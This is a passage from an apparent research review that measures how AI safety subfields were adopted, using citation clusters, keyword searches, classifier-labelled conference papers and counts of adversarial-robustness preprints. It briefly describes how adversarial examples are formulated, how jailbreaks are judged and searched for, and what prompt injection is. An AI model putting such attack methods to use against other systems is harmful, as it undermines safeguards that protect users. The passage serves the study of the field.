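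Dedicated safety organisations can't plausibly have written most of the papers in the robustness clusters, although Toner and Acharya did not sort papers by organisation. By 2021, the clusters had about four times as many relevant papers as the 1,397 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took from their list of insiders, even though those 1,397 cover every safety topic up to mid-2025. The comparison is rough because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not try to collect every paper. The clusters also mix conference papers with journal articles and preprints, so they can't show how much of this work reached the main tracks of ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS.

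### The most-cited papers and the agenda's own cluster

The most-cited papers in the robustness clusters are *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). The earlier paper reported that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify a picture, such as by labelling a school bus an "ostrich". The later one proposed an explanation and had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya counted them. In interpretability, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) had more than twice as many citations as any other paper. It gave researchers a way to see what the inner layers of an image classifier respond to. The leading works in reward learning are a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers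 a goal from observed behaviour.

All six papers came out before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published in 2016. This is partly because older papers have had more time to collect citations. The pattern still suggests that the three literatures had their own starting points, and that a rise in robustness papers after 2016 may be due more to earlier work on adversarial examples than to *Concrete Problems*.

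Toner and Acharya found *Concrete Problems* in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. It was the cluster's second most-cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. The other three are books for a wide audience. The cluster also includes philosophy of intelligence, studies of public opinion and a little technical safety work. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of its papers relevant to AI safety but treated the cluster as supplementary, because fewer than half of the papers were about AI in the technical sense.

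A paper can belong to only one cluster, so robustness researchers may still have used the agenda despite this placement. But the placement suggests that the agenda had more citation links to general writing about AI risk than to any one of the technical literatures it was meant to encourage. A search for papers that cite *Concrete Problems* would therefore miss most of the work on adversarial examples.

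### Countries

The United States published the most in all three areas. China was a clear second in robustness, where its output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but it was far behind in interpretability. The European Union was a close second in interpretability. It was also second in reward learning, though its output there had grown little recently, while China rose to third.

Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged the work on interpretability. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU enacted in 2016, refers to people's right to learn how an organisation has processed their data, and some lawyers read it as a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The timing fits this suggestion, but Toner and Acharya did not test it.

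About 39% of the papers that Rahkovsky and colleagues clustered had no country attached. Toner and Acharya repeated their search with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters, so they probably didn't overlook a separate Chinese-language literature in the databases they used. That check would be harder to repeat on the current map because, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science, the map omits papers available only in China-based journals.

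### What clusters miss

DeepMind's blog post listed distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration as sources of robustness problems. Toner and Acharya searched for terms related to adversarial inputs and exploration but reasonably left out "distributional shift", because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning. Two of their robustness keywords refer directly to adversarial work, but they included no other term for distributional shift. The search is therefore part of the reason adversarial examples dominate the results. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the prestige of adversarial examples led researchers to neglect related problems. Their clusters can't show whether this happened, because they didn't search for the main term for one of those problems.

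*Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge in a science map* (2024) tested how well maps based on citations or text similarity group different kinds of biomedical topic. Papers about a disease clustered well, but papers about a geographical location did not, so someone looking for research on a particular country could find few clusters and wrongly conclude that little research exists. Adversarial examples resemble the disease topics because they have their own founding papers, attacks and defences. Distributional shift is more like the location topics because it affects medical imaging, speech recognition and robotics, and the papers in each field mostly cite other papers in that field. If the comparison holds, a missing cluster is much weaker evidence against adoption than an existing cluster is for it.

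The clusters also change. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had identified their clusters but before they published, so the eight clusters in their brief no longer existed when it came out. They list the closest match for each in the new map and call the matches fairly similar. But a rebuild can make a large difference. One cluster they discarded had 485 papers, covered negotiation, English classes and some interpretability, and scored 15% for relevance. Its closest match in the new map appears in a 2023 CSET study as a cluster on explainable reinforcement learning.

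ETO now runs the map and has since changed the method. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the old clusters sometimes combined very different subjects merely because one paper cited another. Since late 2025, ETO has grouped papers by both their citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The new map has nearly 92,000 clusters, and ETO warns that they don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones. Subtracting an old cluster's size from a new one's therefore doesn't measure how much a topic has grown since 2021.

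The current map is also poorly suited to recent topics because, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset, only papers more than 1,000 days old can shape the clusters. ETO then adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in 2025, so their boundaries reflect research published up to about the end of 2022, when jailbreaks of chatbots were barely a research topic. Papers about jailbreaks now enlarge some older cluster, perhaps the one on adversarial examples, and an analyst who looked only at cluster sizes would think that the older topic had grown.

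### An earlier count by search terms

In 2020, Juric and colleagues tried to measure the same field with search queries instead of clusters. They wrote a query for each of 13 topics and adjusted it in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. They ran the queries in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019. They reported that interpretability and explainability contributed most to the field's growth. Adversarial robustness also grew strongly, as did value alignment, though with fewer papers, while fairness and privacy grew slightly. They described distributional shift, reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) as only just emerging.

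The 90% figure is the share of retrieved papers that were relevant. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed, and some queries were bound to miss many. A paper counted towards distributional shift only if it contained that exact phrase, the words "artificial intelligence" and either "generalization" or "safety". Many papers on the subject use the terms "distribution shift" or "domain adaptation" and never mention artificial intelligence. The value alignment query required the word "ethics", which there is no reason to use in an engineering paper on learning rewards. The low counts for these topics may therefore be due more to the queries than to a lack of research.

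The interpretability count has the opposite problem, because a good part of it probably comes from work on older kinds of models that researchers had long advertised as interpretable, not from attempts to understand neural networks. Across all the safety papers they found, Juric and colleagues list fuzzy systems, decision trees and genetic algorithms among the most common techniques, and the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other. Citation clusters handle this problem better because they separate groups of authors who use the same word but don't cite one another.

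The results include no separate count for machine ethics because its query also covered AI ethics, "friendly AI" and existential risk. They therefore don't show whether work on moral decision-making by machines grew.

### The trustworthy-AI clusters

Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched the Map of Science again with different terms. They took 13 terms, such as "fairness", "privacy", "robustness" and "safety", from a risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of all AI papers. This count is far too high to be useful, because the terms also match unrelated papers. For example, "security" matches a paper on food security. They therefore kept only clusters in which at least 25% of the papers used one of the terms. This left 18 clusters,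 and the titles of the central papers in each looked relevant.

Three of the robustness clusters and the main interpretability cluster in this list most closely match clusters that Toner and Acharya had found. There is no reward-learning cluster, but NIST's list has no term for the subject, so its absence doesn't show how much research there was. The 18 clusters also include several that hardly fit the safety agendas. Three of these are about fooling face or iris scanners, for example by holding a photograph up to the camera.

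Toney and Probasco also counted how many clusters contained each term. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters, "robustness" in 8,758 and "fairness" in 958. They take this as a sign that reliability and robustness have become general standards across AI, while fairness is a specialised research area. That may be right, but common words tend to appear in more clusters whatever the topic, and the figures aren't adjusted for this. A paper that calls its algorithm "robust" in passing counts as much as one devoted to robustness.

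In the adversarial-examples cluster, the share of papers using at least one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57% in the years after about 2017. In the main interpretability cluster, it rose from 42% to 63%. The clusters were growing quickly at the same time, so newcomers may have been more interested in trustworthiness, or authors may have learned which words reviewers and funders liked. Keyword counts can therefore overstate growth in adoption, because a count of papers that mention robustness would rise even if the number of papers on adversarial examples stayed the same.

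Citations between the 18 clusters went mostly to a few topics. The ten papers these clusters cited most all came from three of them, with five on adversarial examples, three on explanation methods and two on federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is missing from the ten, although it had thousands of citations a year earlier. A fault in the records seems more likely than a sudden loss of interest.

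ETO's follow-up, *Who cares about trust?*, counts 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over the latest five years of data and reports that most of the clusters were growing faster than three-quarters of all clusters on the map. The United States and China led again, and ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* reports that a European country was among the top three in 13 of the 18.

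### ETO's 2024 selection

In 2024 ETO searched the map for prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* lists their themes as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. The table compares these themes with the two earlier studies.

| Subfield | Toner and Acharya | Toney and Probasco | ETO's named themes, 2024 |
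|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Three clusters, one of them mainly on testing and verification | Six clusters on attacks, including three on biometric scanners | Data poisoning, a neighbouring topic |
| Distributional shift | None; not a search term | None of its own | Not named |
| Anomaly detection | None; not a search term | None; the nearest is on uncertainty estimates | Out-of-distribution detection |
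| Interpretability | Two clusters | Two clusters | Explainable machine learning |
| Alignment training | Three clusters, mostly robotics | None; no suitable search term | Not named |
| Machine ethics | None; not a search term | None; no suitable search term | Not named |
| Fairness | Outside the study | Two clusters | Algorithmic fairness and gender bias |
| Privacy | Outside the study | Four clusters | Not named |

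Interpretability is the only subfield that appears in all three columns without qualification. Out-of-distribution detection is the most interesting addition, because by 2024 it had a cluster large enough for ETO to notice, and neither earlier study had searched for it by name. Its absence from those studies therefore isn't evidence that it was neglected. Machine ethics has no cluster in the table, but none of the three projects looked for it specifically.

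ETO selected clusters for their growth, so its selection can't show that safety topics grow faster than others. The same applies to a wider search in ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research*, which kept only clusters with at least 2,000 articles in five years and a growth rating in the top tenth. The AI safety and security topics ETO singled out were gender bias in language models, manipulation of face recognition and the leaking of training data. Adversarial examples in general were not among them, but a topic that boomed from 2017 onwards already has many older papers, so it can stay very active and still fail a test of recent growth.

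Since then, researchers have moved towards grouping papers by their text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one program that connects words appearing in the same abstract, and another that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers and groups nearby lists. Grouping by text can bring together papers on the same problem whose authors never cite one another, which might help with a scattered topic such as distributional shift. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied it to 3,550 papers they had already selected as safety or ethics research. Nobody seems to have repeated Toner and Acharya's search on the new map, where combining text similarity with citations could find safety work that its authors never labelled as such.

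## Measuring safety's share of AI research and of conference papers

Citation clusters show where a literature is dense, but not what share of each year's papers is about safety. Measuring that share requires labeling every paper as about safety or not. ETO has done this for English-language AI research as a whole, and two projects from 2026 have done it for large conferences. ETO's estimate is about 2% in both of its reports, while the conference projects found a steep rise.

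### ETO's estimate for all AI research

ETO publishes its numbers in the Research Almanac, a public tool that estimates the number of articles on a topic. The safety numbers come from the classifier that ETO trained on labels produced by keyword rules. This method is called weak supervision because error-prone rules replace most of the human labels. A rule might, for example, label every article that contains the phrase "adversarial example" as safety. If CSET staff had labeled 80 of every 100 such articles as safety research, the rule would pass ETO's 74% threshold.

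A model trained on such labels can still find articles that the rules miss. If articles on adversarial examples often contain the word "perturbation", the model can learn to pick out an article that contains that word but matches none of the rules.

The 74% applies to single rules, so it isn't the accuracy of the finished classifier, for which ETO's explanation gives no figure. False positives matter a lot here because safety research is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI articles are really about safety, and that a classifier finds 160 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. It would report 258 safety articles, or 2.6% instead of 2%, and 98 of them would be mistakes. Yet it would have labelled 98.6% of all the articles correctly. (These error rates are invented, but ETO does warn that its model produces some false positives.)

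ETO considered the year of publication when it wrote its rules for which articles count as safety. If a rule made recent articles more likely to count, some of the measured growth would come from the rule. ETO doesn't explain how it used the year, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The total number of AI articles is also a model's estimate. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* lists separate classifiers for AI and for AI safety, and an error in either would change the share.

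In its first report, ETO estimated that about 30,000 safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. In its next report, covering 2018–2023, ETO estimated about 45,000 articles and growth of 312%, meaning that yearly output roughly quadrupled, with an especially big jump in 2023.

ETO's two reports show that safety was a small part of AI research, but they can't show that its share stayed flat from year to year. Each report gives a single rounded share, 2%, for six years of research, and the two periods have five years in common. Safety's share could have risen from, say, 1.6% to 2.4% without changing the rounded figure.

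Safety articles also had more citations than other AI articles, averaging 33 against 16 in the first report and 28 against 16 in the next. A minority of safety articles probably accounts for much of these higher averages. ETO's current Almanac page gives an average of 48.1 citations for American safety articles. The 1,643 in the most-cited tenth worldwide average 235.3 and received about two-thirds of the citations to American safety articles. The other 10,186 average about 18. AI research in general also has famous papers, so comparing averages is fair, but it doesn't show that a typical safety article is cited more than a typical AI article. It also doesn't show who is citing the safety articles, who could be other safety researchers.

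### Why the American share fell by half

The current Almanac page covers 2019–2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives the American share as 21%, so the total should be about

$$\frac{11{,}829}{0.21} \approx 56{,}000.$$

China's 6,772 articles and 12% share give the same total. Allowing for rounding in the shares of all ten countries that ETO lists, the total must be between about 55,000 and 57,500. The table compares this with the two earlier reports. In the columns for those reports, each country's article count is its share multiplied by the report's total.

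| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 30,000 | 45,000 | 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | 3,600 | 5,400 | 6,772 |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |

The American share fell by almost half while the number of American articles hardly changed. Faster growth in other countries' output must explain some of the fall. Between 2019 and 2024, American output rose by 66%, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%. But this explanation doesn't fit the Chinese figures well, because such fast growth should have raised China's share, which stayed at 12%.

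Missing data probably explains more. ETO notes that some articles have no information about where their authors work. These articles count towards the total but not towards any country, so they lower every country's share. The ten countries on the Almanac page have 31,796 articles between them, with some counted twice because their authors come from more than one country. At least 24,000 articles therefore have no recorded author from any of the ten. Japan is tenth with 931 articles, so it would take 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan to account for the rest. It seems much more likely that a large part of the 24,000 have no country attached.

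ETO also probably revised its data between editions. The two later periods cover 2018 to 2023 and 2019 to 2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number of American articles. Instead, the number fell by about 1,700, which is too much for rounding to explain. Some articles must have lost their country or safety label, or dropped out of the database. The fall from 40% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that American researchers lost interest in safety.

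### Two annual series from conferences

The two conference projects counted papers by year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports the AI Safety Research Tracker's results for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro cover those three conferences and seven others, including the general AI conference AAAI and three conferences on language processing. Both projects use a frontier definition of safety.

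| Year | Safety's share (Tracker) | Safety papers out of all accepted (Tracker) | Safety's share (Silva and Oduro) | Safety papers out of all accepted (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 | – | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 | 0.5% | 34 of 6,946 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% with 2022 | 126 of 16,935 with 2022 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 | see 2021 | see 2021 |
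| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 | 4.0% | 580 of 14,513 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 | 6.4% | 1,282 of 20,160 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 | – | – |

Silva and Oduro show the 2021 and 2022 counts only in a chart, so the figure of 126 papers for those two years combined is their total minus the other years.

The Tracker's count of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, or 111-fold. The conferences accepted about 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, so the share rose much less:

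$$\frac{999/9}{11{,}979/2{,}701} \approx \frac{111}{4.4} \approx 25.$$

Even the 25-fold figure is unreliable, because it depends on a count of nine safety papers in 2019. Chance alone could easily have made that count six or twelve, and the share would then have risen 38-fold or 19-fold. If the classifier missed another nine safety papers that year, the true growth was half as large. The growth from 2023 to 2026 is much more reliable because it starts from 101 papers. Over that period the share rose from 1.5% to 8.3%, or about 5.5-fold.

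The share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. This growth is fast, with no sign yet of slowing down or speeding up.

The Tracker's 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place as of September 2026. NeurIPS supplied about 43% of the three conferences' papers in 2025, so it could change the share noticeably. If it accepts 6,000 papers and 6.1% of them are about safety, the same as the overall share in 2025, the combined share for 2026 would be 7.6%, still well above the year before. The Tracker reports similar shares at all three conferences, so a much lower share at NeurIPS would be surprising. Even without NeurIPS, there are already more safety papers than in 2025, partly because ICLR and ICML together accepted about 70% more papers than the year before.

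The break in both series comes between 2023 and 2024. Researchers wrote most of the papers for the 2024 conferences in 2023 or early 2024, soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The timing fits a response to chatbots better than one to agendas that had been available for two to eight years. The agendas may still have influenced what researchers did once they became interested, but the shares don't measure that influence.

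### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having a second language model, Gemma 4, label samples of the same papers with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and which Roytburg and Miller also used. A kappa of 0 means two labellers agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

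In the first pass, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper, as safety or ethics, for an estimated 98% of papers. Some agreement would be expected by chance, because both models rejected most papers. Two labellers who each kept one paper in eight at random would agree 78% of the time. Agreement is still high after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.89 for the choice to keep or reject a paper and 0.85 for the choice among all four classes.

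The pass that removed papers with only a passing interest in safety or ethics did much worse. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46. The chance agreement between two labellers who confirm shares $a$ and $b$ of the papers is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Silva and Oduro's model confirmed 77% of the papers that reached this stage. They don't print the corresponding figure for Gemma, but a kappa of 0.46 implies that it confirmed about 91%:

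$$p_e = 0.77 \times 0.91 + 0.23 \times 0.09 \approx 0.72, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46.$$

Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less affected when one label is much more common than the other. Its value of 0.79 implies the same 91%. Gemma was therefore more lenient, and nearly all the disagreements must be papers that it would have kept but Silva and Oduro's model removed.

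One of the two researchers then read the title and abstract of every sampled paper on which the models disagreed about an important label. On the confirmation step, the researcher sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that it was right to be stricter. On the first pass, the researcher sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that the original model should have dropped, as one would expect, since Silva and Oduro had told it to keep doubtful papers at that stage. These checks have two weaknesses. The researcher was applying a definition that the project itself had written, and nobody reviewed papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared went unnoticed.

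The confirmation step matters most for the early years. Silva and Oduro report that the confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 points below the first-pass share in every year, though their totals imply an average gap of 1.4 points for safety. They take the steady gap as evidence that the trend is real, and the share does rise by about six percentage points either way. But with a gap of 1.4 points, the first-pass share would have risen only fourfold, from about 1.9% in 2020 to 7.8% in 2025, while the confirmed share rose 13-fold. The step would have removed roughly three-quarters of the candidates in 2020 but only about a fifth in 2025. Most of the difference between fourfold and 13-fold therefore depends on the least reliable label in the study, so the rise in percentage points is the safer number to quote.

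The Tracker post reports no comparable test with a second model or a human reader. The Tracker's makers revised their instructions until the results seemed fair to them. Anyone can use the model's published reasoning to challenge a label, but that reasoning doesn't show how often the labels are wrong.

The two series give shares within 0.3 percentage points of each other in every year they both cover, but this is weak confirmation because they are far from independent. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the two projects count the same number of accepted papers in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024. These three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, so the projects labelled mostly the same papers. Both also used a DeepSeek model and similar classes. If DeepSeek models tend to classify any abstract about a chatbot's behaviour as safety, both series would rise too fast.

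The agreement still makes it unlikely that a programming mistake or a badly worded instruction in one project explains the rise. Silva and Oduro's other seven conferences add some new evidence. So does Gemma, a model from a different developer, which would have kept 12.5% of papers at the first pass, compared with 12.1% for DeepSeek's model. A count using different methods and a different definition would be a better check.

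### The AI Index's broader count

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), comes close to such a count. The yearly report tracks papers on responsible AI, which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. It finds the papers by keyword at six conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the two ethics conferences AIES and FAccT.

The number of responsible-AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025 with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. (A paper can belong to several topics.) But responsible-AI papers made up close to 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

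A rough check on this is to divide Stanford HAI's yearly totals by Silva and Oduro's counts of accepted papers. The results are higher than 8% because they include the two ethics conferences.

| Year | Responsible-AI papers | Accepted papers at the six conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 5,417 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 644 | 6,253 | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 696 | 6,646 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 992 | 8,580 | 11.6% |
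| 2024 | 1,278 | 11,738 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 15,945 | 9.5% |

The share rose a little and then fell back. Most of the fall in 2025 comes from AAAI, where the share dropped from around 13% to 8%. Papers on security and safety increased by 23% between 2024 and 2025, but the six conferences accepted 36% more papers, so the topic's share fell from about 4.4% to 4.0%. The Tracker's share, however, rose from 4.2% to 6.1% in the same year.

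Part of the explanation is probably that work on older topics, such as attacks on image classifiers, lost ground while work on language models gained it. The AI Index would count both, and the Tracker mostly the latter. But the AI Index's keywords also seem to miss a growing number of papers. In 2025, Silva and Oduro classed 6.4% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences as safety and another 4.2% as ethics. The total, 10.6%, is higher than Stanford HAI's 8%, even though the AI Index is also meant to include papers on reliability and on explanation methods for ordinary models. In 2020 Stanford HAI's figure was the higher one, and Silva and Oduro found about 5% for safety and ethics together across all ten conferences. A fixed list of keywords would produce this pattern if researchers had begun to use new words, such as "jailbreak", that weren't on the list.

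The AI Index is therefore good evidence that responsible AI, broadly defined, was already an established part of these conferences in 2019 and 2020, before the 2021 agenda. It is weaker evidence that responsible AI's share of papers has stayed flat since then. Its national figures call for even more caution, because the American count halved from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI points out that China also leads in AI publications generally, but such an abrupt change may partly reflect how the report assigned papers to countries.

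### How a flat 2% fits with a steep rise

ETO's 2% and the Tracker's 8.3% cover periods that hardly overlap. ETO's published shares end in 2022 and 2023, before the conference share rose sharply. The Tracker's share for 2019–2023 was also small, at 215 safety papers among 22,661, or just under 1%.

The two figures also cover very different bodies of work. If 45,000 articles are about 2% of AI research, the total is roughly 2.25 million articles in six years, including those from journals and minor conferences around the world. Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS make up about 1% of that total, so safety's share at these three conferences could rise by ten percentage points and raise ETO's figure by only a tenth of a point. The conference share matters more for measuring adoption by machine learning researchers, because they most want to publish at these conferences. It is weak evidence about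 the engineers and applied scientists who write most of the articles in ETO's database.

Definitions account for the rest of the difference. ETO counts robustness, explanation and bias in any AI system, and much of that work was under way by 2017, so its series starts higher and has less room to multiply. The series based on the frontier definition starts near zero because that definition mostly covers highly capable systems, and few existed in 2019. A researcher can therefore enter the conference series without changing interests. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, someone who went from designing attacks on image classifiers in 2020 to designing attacks on chatbots in 2025 moved from reliability research to safety research. Their data includes the reliability papers and could show how often this happened, but their paper gives no yearly figures for that class. Without those figures, the rise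 from 0.5% to 6.4% is an upper estimate of the new interest in safety at these conferences.

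## Robustness and anomaly detection

The frontier definition of safety excludes most attacks on image classifiers, so the rise in safety's share of conference papers shows little about whether researchers adopted adversarial robustness. Other counts provide much of the missing evidence, and they indicate that the subfield was growing before the first agenda appeared and is still active ten years later. There is less evidence on anomaly detection, mostly because the main datasets don't count it separately.

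### How adversarial robustness grew

Researchers were attacking learning systems well before anyone reported that a neural network could mistake a school bus for an ostrich. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, traces this work back to 2004, when spam filters were an early target. The conference now called NeurIPS held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and AISec, a workshop on AI and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017. Still, output stayed low for years. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) sorts by year the attack and defence papers cited in surveys of computer security, and shows few of either until about 2015.

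The 2014 and 2015 papers on adversarial examples gave the field a problem that fits on one line. The attacker has an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ measures its error, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. A common limit, 8/255, lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A defence's score is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. Adversarial training, one of the main defences, generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. Anyone with a public set of images and a graphics card could try to beat the last published result.

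*Wild Patterns* reports more than 150 preprints on adversarial machine learning in the two years to late 2017. NeurIPS 2017 hosted a contest between attacks and defences, and the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), calls robustness to adversarial examples "an important part of the AI safety problem". The reason it gives is that somebody might use similar weaknesses to take control of a very powerful AI system. So some of the people building the subfield shared the motive behind the safety agendas, even though the 2016 agenda had mentioned security only as a related topic.

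The longest record of what followed is a list of preprints on adversarial examples, which Carlini, who also co-wrote the 2021 agenda, tried to make complete. In his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, he put the total at more than 1,000 papers. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It therefore grew by an average of about 2,200 papers a year, or 1,800 if the figure of 1,000 dates from July 2018, when Carlini first posted the guide.

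A research group at Waseda University then trained a classifier on the list and used it to find newer preprints. It found 2,806 in the following eleven and a half months, or about 2,900 a year. Work on adversarial examples has outlasted the first wave of papers, but it is harder to tell whether it is still growing. The earlier annual counts started at a few hundred and averaged 2,200, so they must have been well above 2,200 by the end, and 2,900 could be a rise, a plateau or even a fall. The new count also includes some papers on other topics, because the group keeps any paper that the classifier scores at 40% or more. One entry for August 2026, for example, is a study of quantum machine learning for detecting attacks on power systems.

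Preprints don't show what the main conferences accepted. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives a figure of more than 400 papers in three years at six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning, with the two kinds of venue publishing at almost the same rate. Suppose that half of them, about 200, appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These conferences accepted 11,044 papers in 2019–2021, roughly the same period, so adversarial robustness would have had a share of about

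$$\frac{200}{11{,}044} \approx 1.8\%.$$

This rough estimate is about three times the share that the AI Safety Research Tracker gives for all safety topics combined (66 of the same 11,044 papers).

The Tracker therefore misses most of the work on adversarial robustness, although it ranks the topic as the largest in safety among its 105 papers from 2020–2022. With so few papers, a handful of borderline decisions can also change which topic comes first. Silva and Oduro put more than half of their 34 safety papers from 2020 under interpretability and related work, and at most six under adversarial robustness. Their stricter rule on vision models probably accounts for much of the difference.

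### Attack, defence and uneven coverage

The agendas prioritised models that withstand attacks, and papers at the general machine learning conferences also focused on defence. The 2021 vision survey found that about 74% of the papers at machine learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. Security research has focused more on attacks, which have outnumbered defences since about 2016 in the papers cited by security surveys. The gap was widest in 2021 and seems to narrow after 2022, but surveys take time to write and cite few recent papers.

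Researchers have had much less success in solving the problem of adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, filtered a large collection of papers down to 1,652 that seemed to propose defences against adversarial examples. It ended up with 46 papers whose results it could reproduce. It also notes that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Paper counts measure effort, and a good deal of the effort in this subfield went into defences that didn't work.

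General machine learning researchers adopted adversarial robustness mainly as a problem about images, and papers at machine learning venues mostly used vision models for their tests. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 papers from 46 venues on models that work with tables, such as a bank's loan records. Nine AI and machine learning conferences published ten of these papers. The number of papers grew from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, which the reviewers connect with growing interest in foundation models and generative AI.

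Even with these limits, adversarial robustness shows all four signs of adoption. Its share rose from almost nothing in 2014 to roughly 2% around 2020. There are far too many papers for dedicated safety organisations to have written most of them. RobustBench gives researchers a common leaderboard, and more than 200 new papers a month were still appearing in the summer of 2026. The early workshops are another reason not to credit the agendas.

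### From image classifiers to chatbots

In recent years many researchers have turned from small models with narrow tasks to large language models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper that ICML accepted in 2026. They are concerned about this shift because robustness to small changes in an image, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved. They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

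In their comparison, much of the old setting disappeared. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes while the picture looks the same, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the chatbot produces something harmful, which has no formal definition. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answer, and it may count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Jailbreaks also have no counterpart to the limit $\epsilon$, because a chatbot should not give dangerous instructions no matter how long or strange the prompt is. Some researchers let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

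Searching for attacks has become harder too. With images, an attacker can calculate which way to adjust each pixel. This calculation works badly for text because text comes in separate words. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do. Companies also change their chatbots without notice, so two teams that test the same chatbot a month apart may be testing different models.

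Adversarial robustness had lasting benchmarks partly because its central problem stayed the same for a decade. Papers on jailbreaks also have benchmarks, but scores from different papers are harder to compare, so a jailbreak benchmark is weaker evidence of cumulative work. Researchers may still reasonably prefer to work on jailbreaks, even though the problem is less well defined, because chatbots have millions of users and image perturbations of 8/255 were never much of a threat to anyone. People who disagree about whether the move to jailbreaks was wise still accept that it happened.

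Work on the older topics continues. The 20 highest-scoring titles in Waseda's list for August 2026 cover topics such as object detection, malware and network intrusion, and several are about models that combine vision with language. None is about jailbreaking a chatbot. Jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads) appear further down the list. This ordering partly reflects the classifier, which learned from a list with many years of older papers and so ranks familiar topics higher.

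### Red-teaming and safeguards

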